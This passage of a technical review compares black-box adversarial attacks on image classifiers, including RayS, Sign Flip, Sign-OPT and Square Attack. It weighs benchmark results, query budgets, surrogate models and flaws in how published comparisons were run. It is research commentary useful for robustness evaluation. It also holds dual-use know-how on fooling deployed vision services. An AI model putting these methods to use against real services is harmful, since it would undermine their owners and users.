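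| DPAttack | the same, for runs of equal signs | signs | L-infinity | untargeted | no | how well signs match the gradient's |
| GuidedRay | whether a ray reaches the target class, then as RayS | signs | L-infinity | both | no | – |
| Bayes attack | whether one perturbation within ε works | continuous, few dimensions | both | both | no | – |
| QE-DBA | one point on a ray, to measure g(θ) | continuous, few dimensions | both | untargeted | no | – |

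Each query in these attacks reveals only whether the image has a label the attacker wants, so a thousand queries yield at most 1,000 bits. That is far too few to choose each of the 150,528 signs for a 224 by 224 colour image separately. The attacker needs a way to set many pixels at once, such as blocks of signs, a small search space or a surrogate's gradient. Sign-OPT averages over random directions instead, which assumes less about the image but takes more queries.

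The attacks also differ in how often they measure the distance to the decision boundary, from OPT, which measures it along every direction it tries, to the Bayes attack, which never measures it.

Apart from the Bayes attack, these hard-label attacks all look for a misclassified image first, usually well outside the perturbation limit ε, and then shrink the perturbation. Score-based attacks usually stay within ε from the start and change the image until a wrong class scores highest. If the queries run out early, the hard-label attacker often has an adversarial example that is too far from the original, while the score-based attacker has a small change that doesn't fool the model. Hard-label attacks can therefore match score-based ones eventually but still need many more queries.

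### Final success rates

The broadest comparison is *BlackboxBench*, in which Zheng and colleagues ran 13 label-only and 16 score-based attacks in a single codebase. The label-only attacks include OPT, Sign-OPT, Sign Flip and RayS. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images, one per class, and limited perturbations to 0.03 in L-infinity norm and 3 in L2 norm. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and targeted ones up to 100,000.

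In the benchmark's untargeted L-infinity attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, almost all the score-based attacks reached high success rates. RayS was the best of the label-only attacks that the benchmark classes as random search, which include Sign Flip and Boundary Attack. OPT and Sign-OPT did much worse, and their perturbations were still large after many queries. CISA, which uses a surrogate model, was the best label-only attack in every setting. RayS also fooled nearly every image in its own paper's tests, at a looser limit of 0.05. On this easy task, therefore, only the best label-only attacks came close to the final success rates of score-based ones.

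The task is too easy to show how close label-only and score-based attacks are, because success rates can't separate attacks that all succeed on nearly every image. Zheng and colleagues also varied the distortion limit for score-based attacks. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%, reached by both Square Attack and the surrogate-based MCG. At 32/255, all but one attack succeeded on every image. The researchers didn't run this test for label-only attacks, on the grounds that these start outside the limit and shrink the perturbation. But they could have counted the images whose final distortion was below each limit, and the counts at 1/255 or 2/255 would show much more clearly how the two groups compare.

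The benchmark's harder tests ran targeted attacks on defended ImageNet models, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 and 100,000 queries. Two of the defences used adversarially trained ResNets, and the third added random noise to the input. RayS and Sign Flip succeeded on more than 70% of images against all three. Three successors of HopSkipJump reached about 40%, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. The best score-based attack was again MCG, which lost 10% to 15% of its success rate compared with the undefended ResNet-50.

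A success rate of 70% against adversarial training is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the two networks had been trained to resist changes of only up to 1/255 and the attack limit was almost eight times as large. In the RayS paper's own tests on five CIFAR-10 defences, RayS came within about 1.3 points of Square Attack on two and beat it on the other three. Both sets of results show that, given enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can do about as well as some attackers who see scores.

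### The number of queries

Djilani and colleagues provide the most direct comparison at a small query budget. They ran Square Attack and Sign Flip on 5,000 ImageNet images with ε = 4/255 and at most 1,000 queries each. The main difference between the two attacks is that Square Attack uses the model's scores. The comparison doesn't include OPT, Sign-OPT or RayS. The first three networks in the table had standard adversarial training, and the other four also had extensive data augmentation and pretraining.

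| Target | Square Attack | Sign Flip | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.6% | 4.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 4.3% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50 | 15.1% | 3.8% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.9% | 1.6% | 28.0% |
| Swin-B | 8.7% | 1.3% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | 8.7% | 1.7% | 26.0% |

Square Attack succeeded on roughly four to seven times as many images as Sign Flip. Sign Flip doesn't have access to the scores, and it also uses its first queries to find an image that the model labels differently from the original and to bring that image closer to the original. This leaves fewer than 500 rounds to get within 4/255.

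There is no equally reliable figure for an undefended network. The paper gives a 79% success rate for Square Attack in two places. The figure seems to refer to the undefended ResNet-50 in one place and to tests with a limit of 16/255 and twice the queries in the other.

Sign Flip's success rate was 4.3% on the defended ResNet-50, while *BlackboxBench* reports rates of 70% or more, even though its attacks were targeted and therefore harder. But *BlackboxBench* allowed 100 times as many queries and a perturbation limit nearly twice as large, and one of its networks had much weaker training. Both results fit a pattern in which label-only attacks do far worse than score-based attacks unless the query budget is very large.

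Neither study shows how many queries Sign Flip or RayS would need to match Square Attack. Zheng and colleagues plot success rates against queries for score-based attacks, but for label-only attacks they plot the mean squared error of the perturbation. That error is a squared L2 measure, but the attacks ran under an L-infinity limit. A sign vector has the largest possible squared error for its L-infinity size, so the plot puts RayS at a disadvantage. Even so, RayS and Sign Flip reached low errors quickly.

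The query gap also depends heavily on the algorithm. Hiding the scores raised the median query count of Ilyas and colleagues' attack more than 200-fold. But Zhang and Yu's label-only attack, which searches only three dimensions, nearly matched its score-based counterpart at 300 queries.

### When scores don't help

In practice, score-based attacks sometimes do worse than label-only attacks. This could not happen with the best possible algorithms, because an attacker who sees scores can always ignore them and run a label-only attack.

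Suya and colleagues studied services that return scores for only the top few classes. They adapted methods that need all the scores and got the best results so far for this kind of access, but their attacks still did worse than attacks that use only the label. This is probably because researchers have worked much less on algorithms for partial scores than on algorithms for labels. Comparing success rates between levels of access is therefore a poor way to measure how useful the extra information is.

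A defender can also alter the model's scores to mislead score-based attackers. AAA, a defence included in *BlackboxBench*, does this while preserving accuracy, and it sharply reduced the success of score-based attacks. Label-only attacks don't use the scores, so Zheng and colleagues tested AAA only against score-based attacks. A label-only attack could do better than a score-based one against a service with this defence, although the benchmark doesn't measure by how much.

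### Why published comparisons disagree

Many of the rankings come from tests that suit one attack better than another. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, including attacks designed for only one. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a sign vector at the benchmark's L-infinity limit of 0.03 has an L2 length of 11.6, almost four times the L2 limit of 3. To meet that L2 limit, RayS would have to keep every change to about 2/255. Sign-OPT is instead at a disadvantage under the L-infinity limit, as it was in the RayS paper's tests. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better at minimizing the perturbation, while gradient-free attacks do better within a fixed limit, especially for L-infinity. A single ranking for both tasks would therefore be misleading.

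*BlackboxBench* also averages queries over successful attacks only. To compare how hard different networks are to attack, it divides this average by the success rate, but this only partly corrects for the failed attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of images against one network, with 1,220 queries on average, and on 40% against another, with 200. The ratios are about 1,280 and 500, so the second network looks easier to attack even though the attack failed on far more images.

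The starting point can change an attack so much that the same name covers two different methods. Ma and colleagues describe RayS as an untargeted attack, and in the GuidedRay tests it never reached a chosen ImageNet class within 10,000 queries. In *BlackboxBench*, however, RayS succeeded on more than 70% of images in targeted attacks against defended models. The benchmark's larger query budget may explain part of the difference. Its shared procedure may also contribute, because it starts from an image that already has the target label, while the original RayS does not.

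The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target class. Zheng and colleagues used the class in the middle of the model's ranking for each image. Targeting the second-ranked class would usually be easier, and targeting the last-ranked class harder, so targeted success rates from different papers may come from quite different tasks.

Researchers have more reason to tune an attack they are introducing than the attacks they compare it with. This may explain why HopSkipJump's results on ResNet-50 differ so much between the RayS and Sign Flip papers. Zheng and colleagues use the settings that each attack's inventors recommended, where these exist. Otherwise, they look for reasonable values and keep them for all types of attack. This treats the attacks alike, but it can still disadvantage an attack whose inventors never tuned it for ImageNet.

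Small samples add random error. The OPT and Sign-OPT papers used 100 images per dataset. If an attack succeeds on half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 images. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their attacks on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, the overall rankings stayed the same, although results for individual images varied widely.

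### Unequal knowledge

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt, how much the model returns, and the quality and the quantity of the data the attacker starts with. They also consider whether the attacker has pretrained models. They found papers that compare a new attack with older ones that were given less information. In one case, the older attack had no surrogate models. When Suya and colleagues added them, it outperformed the newer attack, contrary to the paper's claim.

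This is a problem for any comparison between CISA or Prior-OPT and an attack without surrogates. CISA's lead in *BlackboxBench* shows that surrogates are useful, but its search may be no better than RayS's. A fairer comparison would start RayS from a surrogate's adversarial example.

Even the choice of surrogate can reverse a ranking. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and uses queries to adjust their weights. Against the defended Swin-L, it succeeded on 1.3% of images with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% with adversarially trained ones. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, fell between the two at 8.7%. Against an undefended ResNet-50, BASES did better with ordinary surrogates, succeeding on 81.1% of images compared with 17.9% for adversarially trained ones. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore has to guess which surrogates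 to use, and a test in which they already know this overstates what the attack can do.

Djilani and colleagues compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images, and the results support this explanation. The gradients of defended targets were closer to those of defended surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the surrogate had a very different architecture.

Surrogates also take computing time. In each of 20 weight updates, BASES runs ten attack steps on ten surrogates, or about 2,000 model calls per image, nearly all on the attacker's own machine. Query counts leave out these local calls. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time too. In their tests of attacks that rely only on surrogates, some attacks could run for more steps and succeeded more often when all were given the same amount of time.

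In targeted attacks, images of the target class are another form of knowledge, as GuidedRay's better results with 30 of them showed.

### Ray search against boundary search

In 2025, Ma and colleagues wrote that earlier ray-search methods, among which they count OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS, had not overtaken boundary-search attacks in query efficiency, so researchers had paid them less attention. Their statement is fair for L2 attacks but too broad for L-infinity attacks.

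Under the L2 norm, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump were close in several tests, with Sign-OPT often slightly ahead after enough queries. But by the time of those tests, HopSkipJump had successors that search smaller spaces, such as QEBA. *BlackboxBench* found that QEBA and two similar attacks reduced the perturbation well, while OPT and Sign-OPT left large errors. That test used an L-infinity attack, so it doesn't settle how the methods compare under L2, but it gives no reason to think that OPT or Sign-OPT was ahead.

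Under the L-infinity norm, RayS already outperformed these boundary-search attacks. It succeeded on over 70% of images in the benchmark's tests on defended models, compared with about 40% for QEBA and its relatives. In the RayS paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, it also needed fewer queries than HopSkipJump. CISA did better than RayS in the benchmark, but it used a surrogate model.

Later results strengthen the case for ray search but don't settle it. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT have the lowest L2 distortions in many of their authors' tests, but they also use surrogate models. The fairest L2 comparison is between ARS-OPT-S and the boundary-search attack QEBA, which both search a smaller space without a surrogate. QEBA was slightly better in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. In targeted L-infinity attacks, GuidedRay was ahead of HopSkipJump and Bounce after 5,000 queries.

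The size of the search space seems to matter more than whether the attacker follows a ray or the boundary. Searching a smaller space instead of the full image cut ARS-OPT's distortion on Inception-v4 by more than half, a much larger difference than the gap between ARS-OPT and QEBA. Testing both kinds of attack with the same search space, starting image and surrogates would show how much the choice between rays and the boundary matters.

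### Who ran the tests

The two benchmarks are the most useful independent evidence, but each has limitations. *BlackboxBench* is independent for OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS, but not for Sign Flip, because its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, co-wrote the Sign Flip paper. The tests by Djilani and colleagues are independent for Sign Flip and Square Attack. Their results are much less favourable to Sign Flip, mainly because of the small budget.

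*BlackboxBench* covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so it leaves out Prior-OPT, ARS-OPT, ADBA, DPAttack and GuidedRay. Most of the evidence for these comes from the papers that introduced them. Each team had an interest in its own attack coming first, so the lead it reports for that attack needs more caution than its comparisons between older attacks, which are partly independent. For example, the DPAttack researchers had no obvious reason to favour ADBA over RayS, and they found only a small difference between the two at 1,000 queries. Ma and colleagues were likewise comparing two older attacks when they tested Sign-OPT against HopSkipJump.

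### Targets

Most recent tests are on image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, which now include transformers as well as older convolutional networks. In *BlackboxBench*, a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Results on ResNet-50 alone, which are the most common, may therefore overstate how well an attack works on newer models. Djilani and colleagues also tested large transformers with some of the strongest published defences.

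Work from 2025 and 2026 also covers CLIP, but Ma and colleagues and the DPAttack researchers both attacked it as a classifier, so every query returned a single label. These results don't show how well the attacks would work on a current vision-language model that answers in free text. The attacker would need a rule for which answers count as a success. If the model can give different answers to the same image, a binary search could also fail, as it does with randomized defences. *BlackboxBench* doesn't include such models, and Djilani and colleagues list CLIP and GPT among the models they didn't test.

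The evidence on commercial services is older, with tests on Clarifai dating from 2017 and those on Tencent's two services from 2020 and 2023. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could be a highly effective basic defence for systems accessed through an online interface, but they tested only publicly available models. A real service may also resize or compress each image, which could change the success rate and the number of queries an attacker needs.
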